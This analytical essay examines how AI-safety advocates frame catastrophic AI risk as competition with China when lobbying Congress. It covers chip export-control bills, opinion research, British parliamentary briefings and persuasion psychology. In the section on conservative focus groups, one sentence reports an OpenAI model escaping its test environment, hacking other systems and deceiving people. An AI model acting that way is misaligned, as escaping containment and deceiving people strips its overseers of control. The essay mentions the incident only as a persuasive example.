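*Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* shows in more detail how a message gets softer. In it, hath interviews Orpheus, the pen name of an advocate then at the Center for AI Safety, about the 50 to 70 meetings he had with congressional staff in May and June 2023. Orpheus told staff that he worked on global security risks from advanced AI. He listed loss of control among the dangers, but it was rarely the main thing he tried to get across. He says he didn't hide it, and that he would probably stress it more if he did the meetings again. Staff sometimes asked, without prompting, how the government could regulate AI without losing to China.

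Orpheus distinguishes telling people what you actually think, which he calls "high-directness advocacy", from telling them whatever will be well received. He was surprised by how strongly the culture around AI policy in Washington discouraged directness, though he accepts that some people there would lose influence if they were fully direct. He says the pressure came largely from other people who worried about AI, and hardly at all from congressional staff, whom he found open-minded. One fairly prominent person in AI governance had told him not to go to Washington.

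Others chose security language more deliberately. In *How Policy Changes are Effectively Implemented within the US Government*, Austin Carson, who now runs the Washington nonprofit SeedAI, recalls that from about 2017 he wanted officials to study what could go wrong when language models make recommendations from large streams of data. He decided that the easiest way to get a rigorous look at such a system's security was to talk about it in "a contested environment", where Russian and Chinese hackers constantly try to break it. The wording also suited the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. He and a colleague sought an amendment to that bill, and getting the language through took about three years of asking. Carson presented foreign rivals as a severe test of the software, and someone who wanted AI to advance slowly could use the same argument just as well.

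The Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group that has since closed, held 406 meetings with congressional staff in two years. *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, written by a former employee, calls for a successor that presents catastrophic risk as such, without "more immediately palatable language". The Center itself asked for a licensing system for advanced AI and published a report on the flaws in the idea of a US-China race, but it also drew staff in with briefings on education, cybersecurity and jobs, subjects they already cared about. The former employee also suggests that donors consider several groups with a security emphasis, including the AI Policy Network and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, and is bothered less that other groups speak differently than that nobody is left to speak frankly.

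Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety told Lawfare, a publication on national-security law, that "AGI" covers too much and that talking about specific capabilities is often more useful for geopolitics. He keeps the word "superintelligence" because a system that really deserved the name could plausibly destabilise relations between states. His reason for these choices is clarity, and he doesn't suggest that they conceal anything.

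Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who leads the AI Policy Network's lobbying, has used both kinds of language before lawmakers. In a news report that Rep. Min's office reposted, he warned that the country could lose its competitive edge in AI if Congress did not act on key national-security concerns. At another hearing he spoke of a race of "humanity against time", because any nation that developed superintelligence could lose control of it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed that hearing in *Congress Asks Better Questions*. He praised much of what Jack Clark of Anthropic said there but complained that Clark kept pulling back and emphasising lesser concerns. Mowshowitz couldn't know why Clark did this. Clark may have been careful with his audience, or he may worry less than Mowshowitz does.

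### Four practices

These accounts describe different things, and some are easier to defend than others. Suppose an advocate wants to keep advanced chips out of China, mainly to give everyone more time to make AI safe. The advocate is talking to a Senate aide who wants America to win. The table gives four invented remarks.

| Practice | What the advocate says | Does the advocate believe it? | What the aide may wrongly conclude |
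|---|---|---|---|
| Translating a sincere concern | "An AI that stops obeying its operators is a security threat, whoever built it." | Yes, and it is the main reason | That defence agencies can deal with it alone |
| Stressing one true reason among several | "These chips would help China's army." | Yes, but it is a minor reason | That it is the main reason |
| Arguing from a premise one rejects | "If you want to beat China to superintelligence, don't sell it the chips." | The link, but not the goal | That the advocate shares the goal |
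| Hiding one's view | "We have to beat China to superintelligence, so don't sell it the chips." | No | That the advocate wants America to build it |

Carson expressed his concern in different terms. Orpheus emphasized some of his reasons over others, which is common in politics and not specific to China. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes present-day economic troubles as a possible way to start talking about extinction. In it, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First says that people feel these troubles now, but that this "doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet", the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films.

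From Duleba's description, the people she complains about could be either choosing among their true reasons or hiding their views. One way to tell would be to ask them directly whether they want America to reach superintelligence first. An advocate who has chosen a convenient but true reason can answer truthfully without disrupting the meeting, while one who has hidden a view would have to lie or do a lot of explaining.

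The last two remarks in the table differ by little more than the word "if". An advocate who makes the same case at every meeting can easily start leaving out the word, and a busy aide can miss it. Translation also carries less risk that advocates will persuade themselves about racing, because they can call disobedient AI a security threat without arguing anything about China.

### Arguing from the other side's premise

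In May 2025 the Trump administration withdrew the diffusion rule, a worldwide licensing framework for AI chips. In *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion*, Zvi (2025) accused the government of being determined to lose the AI race in the name of winning it. He wrote that if Washington was going to put winning first, it should at least try to win. David Sacks had complained that the rule stopped even close partners from adopting American technology. Zvi agreed that countries such as Poland and Portugal deserved easier terms, but he thought the chips would in practice go to the Gulf states and Malaysia, and that many would end up in China.

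That is an odd thing to hear from someone who fears what the winner will build. A commenter called orthonormal explained it with three propositions:

- X: it is good for the United States to build superintelligence fast, before China does.
- Y: the United States should have some diffusion rules that make it harder for China to catch up.
- Z: nobody should build superintelligence soon.

On this reading, Zvi believes Z and thinks it leads to Y. His readers believe X and reject Y. He is unlikely to persuade them of Z in one blog post, so he argues that X also leads to Y. If he is right, they can't consistently believe X and oppose the rule, and he hopes they will drop their opposition. He can make this argument without asserting X.

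Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, objected in the comments under Zvi's post. He thinks people in AI safety often make a mistake he calls "jumping down the slippery slope". They work out in the abstract that everyone will end up in some bad situation, such as an all-out race, and then feel almost offended when others don't go there. He says he feels a similar urge to explain economics to a kind shopkeeper who charges less than the market price. He also tells the old joke about an engineer who, lying under a jammed guillotine, points out what is wrong with it. Ngo asks why, if the government is bad at racing, someone who fears the race would help it improve. He also thinks a real effort to win is the opposite of what would encourage international cooperation.

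Orthonormal's reply is only about logic, but it easily extends to honesty. Reasoning from other people's beliefs deceives nobody if the speaker makes their own beliefs plain, as Zvi did. Near the top of the post, he says he disagrees with putting victory over China ahead of humanity's survival and control of its future. Further down, he says that if America wins simply by going as fast as possible, the AIs will own the future rather than America.

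Disclosure doesn't answer Ngo, however, because he was complaining about the effects of the argument. The engineer in the joke is perfectly honest.

How bad the effects are depends on what else X implies. Besides restricting chip sales, a government that wants to build superintelligence fast has reason to build power stations for data centres and recruit the world's best researchers. Zvi recommends both in the same post. Someone who believes Z should want the chip rule without the power stations, or at least not propose them. An advocate who borrows the premise of a race can limit the damage by asking only for measures that Z also supports.

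Zvi also partly shared the premise himself. He writes in the same post, "I strongly want America to have the lead in frontier highly capable AI". He can consistently want that and also want everyone to go slowly, as Amodei does. But it puts him closer to X than orthonormal's summary suggests, and a reader in government could understandably miss the difference.

Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, doubts that Z leads to Y. He welcomes government blunders that slow only the United States, such as a failed expansion of nuclear power. He sees some good in selling chips abroad, because the buyers would use them less well or wouldn't use them to build AGI at all. He thinks China has little wish to race unless American companies provoke it. He takes seriously the counterargument that a ban on AGI research would be easier to enforce if the chips stayed in Western hands, but he would give that up for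 a few more years before AGI arrives. If Ruthenis is right, someone who believes Z has no good reason to support the chip rule, and the case for it rests entirely on a premise that the speaker rejects. Zvi's defenders therefore need to show that the rule would slow the most dangerous work, or make it easier to stop, as well as slowing China.

### The "careless talk" complaint

Some advocates may not have chosen their words deliberately. In *Careless talk on US-China AI competition?*, Sourbut (2023) published an email complaining to the Center for AI Safety about its newsletter. An August issue said that the US and China had been competing for access to AI chips for years. It also said that "China has made several efforts to preserve their chip access", and listed smuggling, buying chips just under the legal limit and investing in a domestic industry.

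Sourbut, himself a safety researcher, asked who this "China" was. He said that smugglers, private companies and ministries had done these things for their own reasons, and that an American company, Nvidia, had designed the chips that fell just under the limit. He argued that companies compete hardest within their own markets, so Google cares much more about Microsoft's supply of chips than about Alibaba's. He feared that writing about two countries as if they were two people encourages an us-against-them mentality, which makes it harder to think and closes off outcomes good for both. He suspected that the ready-made categories were distorting how people saw the subject, and thought other organisations were doing worse.

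The newsletter's team agreed. They rewrote the passage to say that Nvidia had designed a chip to stay within the rules and that other chips had been smuggled into China, and they deleted the sentence about the two countries competing. They wrote that they avoided recommending a race with China, even when they reported on governments that wanted one, because zero-sum thinking about AI can encourage racing, excuse cutting corners on safety and hinder cooperation. Sourbut called the answer exemplary.

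The exchange is minor, but it shows hawkish wording entering a safety group's writing with no sign of a plan to win access. The team disowned the wording as soon as somebody pointed it out. The exchange also shows that these writers opposed racing in September 2023. The Center's lobbying arm later took up chip security as a national-security cause. That is at least a change of emphasis, though "Superintelligence Strategy", the strategy behind it, still warns against a bid for dominance.

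Soon after the exchange, Sourbut became a civil servant at Britain's AI Safety Institute, and he says he has mostly avoided commenting publicly on AI and politics since then. This is a small example of selection, in which a critic left the public argument without changing his mind.

### Candour or access

One argument for adapting the message is that congressional staff have little time for AI. The executive director of the Center for AI Policy estimated that an average congressional aide may have 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about it. An advocate who uses that time to talk about human extinction may sound like science fiction and achieve nothing, while one who talks about stolen models or hostile hackers is describing real dangers and may be invited back to describe others. Laws usually pass because people support them for different reasons, and nobody thinks a senator has been tricked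 when a farmer and an environmentalist back the same bill. Small measures can also matter a lot if they are in place when a crisis comes. There is some evidence on whether security language actually gets advocates more access.

Duleba expects legislators' bargaining to turn most laws meant to keep humanity alive into ineffective compromises. She thinks legislators will pass and enforce strong enough laws only if they understand that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children. MIRI accepts that officials may take it less seriously or stop inviting it for a while, but it is counting on a reputation for straight talk to outlast that. Duleba acknowledges that the institute may be making mistakes.

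Another argument for candour, which she doesn't make, is that officials who support chip controls in order to beat China will support them only as long as they think the controls serve that goal. Sacks shared the goal but concluded that America should sell the chips. Advocates who had argued only from that goal could say that he had misjudged the market, but they had given officials no other reason to refuse. In a comment, a reader of the AI policy writer Anton Leicht pointed to a similar problem in the 1950s, when American scientists who wanted a nuclear test ban found that they had to uphold the nuclear deterrent to have any influence.

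Advocates may risk less than they suppose by speaking candidly about China. In 2024 Helen Toner told the Senate that the fear of falling behind China was "not nearly as strong as it seems at first glance" as an argument against regulating AI. She kept her access to lawmakers, who heard from her again the following May. Toner has unusual standing as a researcher on Chinese AI who also supports export controls, and a campaigner without it might have fared worse.

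Much of the disagreement arises because the groups want different policies. Chip controls and better security at AI laboratories suit both supporters and opponents of racing, so an advocate who wants only those things loses little by using the other side's reasons. But an official who is convinced that America must reach superintelligence first has a reason to refuse a worldwide halt. Borrowed arguments are therefore most counterproductive for the people Duleba describes, if they share MIRI's goal as well as its fears, because every official they win over with talk of the race becomes harder to persuade to support the halt they privately want.

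## Whether the framing won access and what else it brought

Advocates who soften their message assume that speaking more plainly would reduce their influence. A congressional office might refuse to meet them, ignore their advice, or take it for reasons that later lead the office to support policies they did not want. Meetings seem fairly easy to get. Orpheus had 50 or more in two months and the Center for AI Policy had 406 in two years, and neither relied on a promise to beat China. It is harder to establish what each kind of argument achieved in those meetings.

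### What voters respond to

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which of 18 short messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time. Each message therefore appeared about 3,500 times.

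Of the six themes, jobs ranked first and children second. Existential risk ranked last overall, and its best result was fourth place among people aged 18 to 24. Weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle but did best among Trump voters and the oldest respondents, which the researchers attribute to a worldview centred on security. This gives some support to the belief that conservatives will listen to a security argument. However, none of the themes was about China, and the researchers suspect that worry about world events raised the score for weapons.

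A forced choice like this only ranks messages against one another, so a theme can come last and still persuade people. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% of people are concerned about losing control of AI, and some of them may simply think jobs make a better petition. The researchers explain the low score by saying that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers outside their own experience. These are reasonable guesses from older psychology, but the experiment didn't test them.

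Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), a smaller study from that summer, dealt more directly with the problem that advocates face with conservatives. The research firm held two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial as they listened to a script to show which lines they liked. The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had all warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

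For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a sizeable effect and says participants no longer dismissed future dangers as fearmongering.

The firm gives no sample sizes, and it changed other things between the rounds. In the new script, it acknowledged that AI risk sounds like Hollywood and replaced a weak argument that AI makes people dumber with a stronger one that it dehumanises them, so it is uncertain how much of the effect came from the incident. Still, a plain story about an AI system that its makers had failed to contain seems to be what moved these conservatives. Advocates in Washington have often avoided that subject with such audiences.

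Conservatives in the groups worried more than liberals about China getting advanced chips and using them against the United States. Some of the men feared that if America regulated itself, nothing would make China do the same. Companies cite this fear as a reason not to regulate, but most of the men who expressed it supported a binding international agreement.

Participants also supported all six policies that Engagious put to them, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. These included government testing of AI systems, a "kill switch" for use in a crisis and stronger export controls on chips. Advocates may therefore be able to win voters' support for chip controls without invoking a race with China.

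Larger surveys find that people want both leadership and restraint. In a June survey of 3,488 American adults by Pew Research Center (2026), only 22% said it was not too important or not at all important for the United States to lead the world in AI. But in a poll covered by Semafor, more people supported guardrails on AI than believed America must lead China in technology. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative workers who fear for their jobs, commissioned that poll, so its wording may have favoured guardrails.

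*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment in seven countries, in which people chose between hypothetical policies that differed in several features at once. On average, respondents preferred safety to innovation and international rules to national ones. The preference for international rules was modest for AI in workplaces and policing and stronger for military AI. We would expect the opposite if thinking about military uses made people want their country to act alone.

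*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, found that people who saw AI as risky were more likely to support military uses of it, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. One explanation they offer is a security dilemma, in which fear of what a rival may build makes people want to build it too. Another is that people who rate the risks highly just think AI is important. The survey found a correlation, so it can't settle which explanation is right. If the first is correct, even a candid campaign about the dangers of AI could increase support for an arms race without mentioning China.

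### Telling lawmakers about extinction

None of these surveys sampled lawmakers, and Trippenbach and colleagues point out that institutions and elites mostly decide policy on subjects the public pays little attention to. The fullest record of how lawmakers respond to warnings about extinction comes from Britain. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes her work for ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. She gave 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026. About 42% were for MPs, 35% for members of the House of Lords, and most of the rest for members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

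ControlAI asked parliamentarians to sign a statement that opens by saying that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and heads of AI companies want the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. When the group first showed it to some MPs and parliamentary staff, they all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". García Martínez says she too sometimes believed it wouldn't work. By February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians from several parties had signed.

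Advocates who recommend candour can fairly cite this campaign, because the people who gave ControlAI the usual advice about sounding weird were experienced insiders, and they were wrong. But the campaign doesn't show whether extinction warnings work better than security language, because the same statement also says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and a parliamentarian could have signed mainly because of that sentence. In its impact report for 2025, ControlAI describes the signatories as lawmakers who recognise superintelligence as a national security threat. ControlAI therefore also uses national-security framing, in that it presents AI as a matter for the people who protect the country, but it leaves out the rival state, which removes most of the pressure to race.

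Some of the signatures also had little to do with wording. García Martínez herself says that the first ten were the hardest to get, and that after 40 or 50, existing supporters began introducing their colleagues. She also mentions that constituents sent emails and that sexualised deepfakes had made some parliamentarians doubt that existing laws were adequate. ControlAI says it briefed more than 200 parliamentarians and gathered more than 110 British signatories, which suggests that about half of those briefed signed, though some signatories may not have been briefed.

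Politicians risk little by signing, and Parliament has yet to pass a law on superintelligence. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* describes an amendment with 11 co-sponsors from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru, a Welsh party. According to the same source, this was the first proposed British legislation to recognise superintelligence as a national security threat, and the Commons had not yet considered it. ControlAI also drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills like this one, introduced by individual members without government backing, very rarely become law.

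Advocates will probably have a harder time in Washington. García Martínez met parliamentarians in person at 126 of the 140 briefings, while American advocates spend much of their time with staff. A British MP who calls for a ban gives up little, because Britain isn't one of the two countries in the supposed race, but an American senator who does so has to answer the question that staff put to Orpheus about losing to China. The industry also has more lobbyists in Washington. Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together had 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, by a count that García Martínez quotes.

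The two places are alike in one respect. García Martínez also quotes an American advocate, Mass_Driver, who found in 2024 and 2025 that many congressional offices lacked basic facts about AI. One representative didn't know that people can't simply read how a language model works, and the director of a district office asked for help explaining what a data centre is. Offices like these have no settled opinion about superintelligence, so a blunt advocate can't offend them by contradicting one. They may also adopt the first explanation they hear, which could as easily come from a lobbyist as from a safety advocate.

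The direct case has sponsors in Congress. PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that on 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would ban superintelligence and create a federal agency for advanced AI. On the same day, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer held a news conference with Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim about President Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) covered it as part of the fight over chips. Restricting chips to China had the support of the Democratic leadership and many Republicans, a broader coalition than the two leading progressives behind the ban. This difference is probably the clearest sign of what talk of China can achieve in Congress. It is weaker evidence of what safety advocates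 achieved by such talk, because many of those politicians were already suspicious of China.

### Chips in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the GAIN AI Act tested how far that support would go. The bill, whose Republican champion was Jim Banks of Indiana, would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before selling advanced chips to China. Safety advocates had mixed reasons to like it, because it would have slowed China in the AI race by sending chips to American data centres instead.

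With White House support, Nvidia successfully lobbied to have the measure removed from the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Banks's later complaint to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it. Nvidia also attacked the thinking behind chip restrictions as the work of "doomers". So talking about competition with China did not hide that some of the bill's support came from AI safety advocates. Opponents could still use that connection to discredit a bill about who gets to buy chips first, and advocates who had kept quiet about their fears were called doomers anyway.

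In December 2025, as the defence bill went through without the measure, the Trump administration decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, as David Sacks had recommended in his version of the race argument. Officials had accepted that America had to win the race, which many advocates had encouraged them to believe, and decided that selling chips was a way to win. The sales mattered less than either side expected, since by December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s to China and had told investors to expect no revenue there. It had still made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the previous quarter.

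Banks tried again in 2026 with the AI Overwatch Act. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported in July that he had got it into the Senate's version of the defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. Two more bills, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, were set to be added. The table gives the bills' main provisions as of early December, with an assessment of what each offers someone who mainly fears loss of control.

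| Provision | Bill | What it offers someone who fears loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| No sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months | AI Overwatch Act | Slows Chinese laboratories and leaves American ones alone |
| Curbs on Chinese firms' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres | AI Overwatch Act | Gives officials practice in checking who uses rented chips |
| Location tracking or inventory checks for exported chips | Chip Security Act | Could help to verify a future limit on training |
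| Limits on selling and servicing chipmaking equipment | MATCH Act | Keeps production in a few countries, where a limit is easier to enforce |

In the remarks Faisal reports, the sponsors give none of the reasons in the last column. Warren, who backs all three bills, summed up by saying that America should send China neither chips nor the equipment to make them, and should tag any chip that leaves the country. Still, the tracking rule would be as useful for stopping a dangerous training run as for catching smugglers, so an advocate can support it without wanting the United States to go faster. The case for banning Blackwell sales depends much more on what American companies do with their lead.

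A scandal changed the bills' prospects in November. Huang resigned after reports of a romantic relationship with a businesswoman whom American authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing denies that she is a spy. Nvidia reinstated Huang 11 days after he resigned. The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson as seeing "a developing consensus in Congress" on limiting China's access to the technology. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed.

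None of the measures had become law by 4 December. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said there was up to a 65% chance that at least a couple would pass. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expected Trump to sign the defence bill with almost anything in it, because he wanted its military spending.

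The years 2025 and 2026 can be roughly compared because the sponsor, the argument about China and the defence bill were the same in both. The measure failed in 2025 and came close to passing in 2026. The argument can't explain the difference because it didn't change. The scandal is the obvious possible explanation, but there are others. The Senate had taken up the bills four months before the scandal broke, the H200 decision had annoyed members of both parties, and Banks's complaint to Huang implies that Nvidia now said it supported the legislation. Negotiators had also softened the MATCH Act so that toolmakers could service restricted machines in China with American permission.

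The framing probably mattered in a less direct way. Because people had spent years describing chips as a security problem, the bills were already written when a spy story reached the front pages, and lawmakers could immediately see why the story was relevant. If the news had been about an AI that escaped its operators, those bills would not have addressed the problem well. Congress would have needed bills on testing and containment, and advocates would have needed to spend the preceding years explaining why those measures were necessary.

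### The China argument against safety rules

Opponents of regulation had been using the same argument throughout. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* calls their position the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country has to give up safety oversight to win the race. For example, supporters of the ten-year ban on state AI laws that the House of Representatives passed in May 2025 warned that America would lose the AI arms race to China without it. If the ban had become law, states could not have passed the kind of safety rules that advocates were seeking in California and New York.

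At a summit in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance had warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. He also accused authoritarian regimes of stealing AI to strengthen their armed forces and spy services. In March, OpenAI told the government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google wrote that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition.

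There is better evidence that people made the China argument than that it worked. The Senate removed the ban on state laws by 99 votes to 1. In California, Andreessen Horowitz's website said that the safety bill SB 1047 would let China take the lead, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. But in his veto message he stressed a different objection, that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not anyone used them for risky purposes. He may have had other reasons that he did not give. Companies' general opposition and their importance to California's economy could explain the veto even if the China argument had no effect.

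The Regulation Sacrifice rests on three assumptions: that a technological lead lasts, that regulation slows companies down a great deal, and that the added speed is worth more to national security than the safety a country gives up for it. An advocate who argues for chip controls because America must stay ahead has conceded that a lead lasts, but can still dispute the other two assumptions. Advocates who want both regulation and chip controls have to make this argument every time, and it is harder to fit into a short meeting than the claim that rules help China.

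The first assumption may be the weakest. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a measure on which the performance gap between the best American and Chinese systems fell from nine per cent to two per cent in 13 months. If leads disappear that fast, it makes little sense to give up safety rules for the sake of one. Supporters of export controls would reply that the gap should widen as chips become scarcer in China, and that 13 months is a short time to judge by. But they can't easily tell Congress both that the lead is secure enough to leave room for regulation and that a shipment of chips would end it.

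Companies would have used the China argument without the advocates. Altman and Zuckerberg were citing China by 2017 and 2018, before there was much of a safety lobby in Washington. But by warning about China themselves, advocates made that argument harder for them to answer. Toner had not built her case on the fear of falling behind, so she could tell the Senate that this fear was weaker than it looked. An advocate who had repeatedly warned of a Chinese lead would have found that awkward to say.

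### Contact with Beijing

The American and Chinese governments kept talking about AI after the October 2022 controls, which is evidence against critics' further fear that the framing rules out cooperation. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi met in September 2026, when the three chip bills were already in the Senate's draft.

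These contacts required little of either government. In the statement on nuclear weapons, neither gave up anything it wanted, and no treaty limits how either develops AI. It is also impossible to know what the two countries would have agreed to if Washington had never restricted chip exports.

China's public reaction has been hostile. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that when the three bills were added to the defence bill, China's embassy rejected the inclusion of "negative content about China". The embassy's spokesman told the United States to stop politicising and weaponising trade and technology. When Amodei called for a slowdown and also asked for tighter chip controls, Beijing called it a Cold War script. That response is more worrying for safety advocates, because a Chinese government afraid of losing control of AI might have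 wanted a slowdown. The request for controls gave Beijing an easy reason to dismiss the whole plan, though it might have dismissed a plan from an American chief executive anyway.

Export controls could also help a negotiator, since a president can offer to relax them in exchange for limits on AI. The H200 decision showed that an administration is willing to relax them, but the new bills would make that harder. Besides the 18-month ban on the best chips, the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. If a president promised Xi a shipment of chips in return for inspections of Chinese data centres, members of Congress who had learned to see every such sale as a defeat could block it.

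## Laboratory experiments on arguing and believing

Talking about China may also have influenced the advocates themselves. Since the 1950s, psychologists have run experiments on whether people come to believe what they argue. Typically, students write a short essay or give a short talk for a position they oppose, then rate their own opinion a few minutes later. On average, their opinions move a little towards what they argued. Psychologists have disagreed for decades about why, and their explanations lead to different predictions about which advocates are likely to change their minds.

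### Four ways that arguing might change a belief

The best-known explanation is cognitive dissonance, which Leon Festinger proposed in 1957. He thought people feel discomfort when their beliefs and actions conflict, and try to relieve it. Someone who has argued for a view she rejects can't take the argument back, so she may change her view instead. She has less need to if she has a good excuse for arguing, such as a large fee or an order from her boss. The theory therefore makes the odd prediction that people will change their views most when they get little for arguing and could easily have refused.

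Festinger and James Carlsmith tested this in 1959. They had students spend an hour on dull tasks such as turning pegs, then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next student that the tasks were enjoyable. Students who got $1 later rated the tasks as mildly enjoyable, while those who got $20 rated them as about neutral.

In the 1960s, Daryl Bem explained the same result without assuming that people felt any discomfort. In his theory of self-perception, people often aren't sure what they think and work it out from what they do, much as they would judge a stranger's views. A stranger who praises a dull task for $1 probably liked it, but one who does so for $20 may just want the money. Bem's theory predicts that people change their views calmly, and mostly on subjects where they had no firm view.

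A third possibility is that people who have to argue for one side look for reasons that support it, find some good ones, and look less hard for counterarguments. Irving Janis and Bert King found early evidence for this in 1954. They had students give a talk from a prepared outline while others listened. On two of the three topics, the speakers moved further towards the talk's conclusion than the listeners did, and improvising seemed to increase the effect. If one-sided search is the cause, people's beliefs should change in proportion to the good arguments they come up with, whether or not they volunteered, and reading out somebody else's script should have less effect.

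In the last mechanism, speakers adjust what they say to suit their audience, which is called audience tuning, and this changes what they remember. In 1978 Tory Higgins and William Rholes gave students a description of a man whose behaviour could be seen as, for example, either persistent or stubborn. The students then described him to a listener who supposedly liked or disliked him, and they slanted their descriptions to match the listener's opinion. When they later tried to recall the original text, they remembered it with their own slant, and the distortion was greater after about two weeks. Students who knew the listener's opinion but never wrote a description did not show this effect. Unlike the other mechanisms, this one predicts that speakers will misremember the facts to fit their listener's opinion.

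Tuning a description to a listener doesn't always alter the speaker's memory. Gerald Echterhoff, Higgins and Stephan Groll found in 2005 that it did so when speakers addressed a member of their own group but not an outsider, and that the difference depended on how far they trusted the listener's judgement. In later experiments, speakers who slanted a description to earn a reward kept an accurate memory. An advocate who privately thinks a China hawk is wrong, and uses hawkish language only to get a bill passed, may therefore be fairly safe from this effect. An advocate who respects the hawks and wants to see the problem as they do is at more risk.

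The table applies each mechanism to AI safety advocates.

| Mechanism | Advocates who should change most | Other signs to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive dissonance | Those who oppose racing but freely choose to argue for it | Discomfort that eases once the belief has changed |
| Self-perception | Those who had no firm view of China when they started | No discomfort at any stage |
| One-sided search | Those who research and write the memos, willingly or not | Many reasons to fear China and few objections to them |
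| Audience tuning | Those who brief hawks whose judgement they trust | Ambiguous facts about China remembered as alarming ones |

### Thirty-nine laboratories and one essay

Most of the evidence for dissonance comes from small studies. In 1983 Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper asked 30 students to write about a ban on alcohol on campus. Those who freely chose to argue for the ban, which they opposed, moved much further towards it than the others did. Few experiments on opinions find an effect as large as this one, which had a d of 2.40 (the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores). If scores follow a bell curve, a random member of the higher group would score higher than a random member of the lower group about 96% of the time.

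In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024), Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues ran an improved version of the induced-compliance experiment with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. A journal approved their design and main analyses before they collected the data, so they could not choose an analysis afterwards because it gave the result they wanted.

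In most laboratories, students learned that their university was considering a substantial rise in tuition fees. (Two laboratories used harder exams or 6 a.m. classes instead.) Nearly all the laboratories had surveyed students about the idea at least a week earlier, and the average rating was about 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 9. Two groups then had up to five minutes to write arguments for the rise, which they believed would go to the committee making the decision. The experimenter simply told one group to begin. The experimenter reminded the other group that they could refuse, asked whether they were willing, and gave them a consent form to sign. A third group, also free to refuse, suggested other subjects for the committee to study. Their ratings showed how much opinions would change without writing in favour of the rise.

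| Group | Felt free to decline (1 to 9) | Support for the policy afterwards (1 to 9) | Change since the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued in favour, reminded of choice | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| Argued in favour, told to begin | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 |
| Neutral essay, reminded of choice | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 |

Students who freely wrote for the policy ended up more favourable to it than those who wrote the neutral essay (d = 0.26, 95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.34). When Vaidis and colleagues measured change since the survey instead, d was 0.31. Free choice made no detectable difference between the two groups that argued in favour, with a d of −0.03 for final opinions (interval −0.10 to 0.04) and 0.02 for change. The researchers found the same pattern when they left out students who had ignored the instructions, and found no significant variation between laboratories.

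A d of 0.26 is small. By the same bell-curve calculation, a random student who had argued for the policy would favour it more than a random student from the neutral group about 57% of the time. Few of the essay writers came to support the policy, since their average score was still 2.6 on a scale where 5 is the midpoint.

The neutral group also moved up by almost half a point, so about half of the writers' apparent movement had nothing to do with arguing. One likely reason is that most students started near the bottom of the scale and had little room to move down. It would be easy to overestimate the effect of arguing on AI safety advocates in a similar way, because their opinions of China may have hardened since 2018 along with those of people who never wrote a memo.

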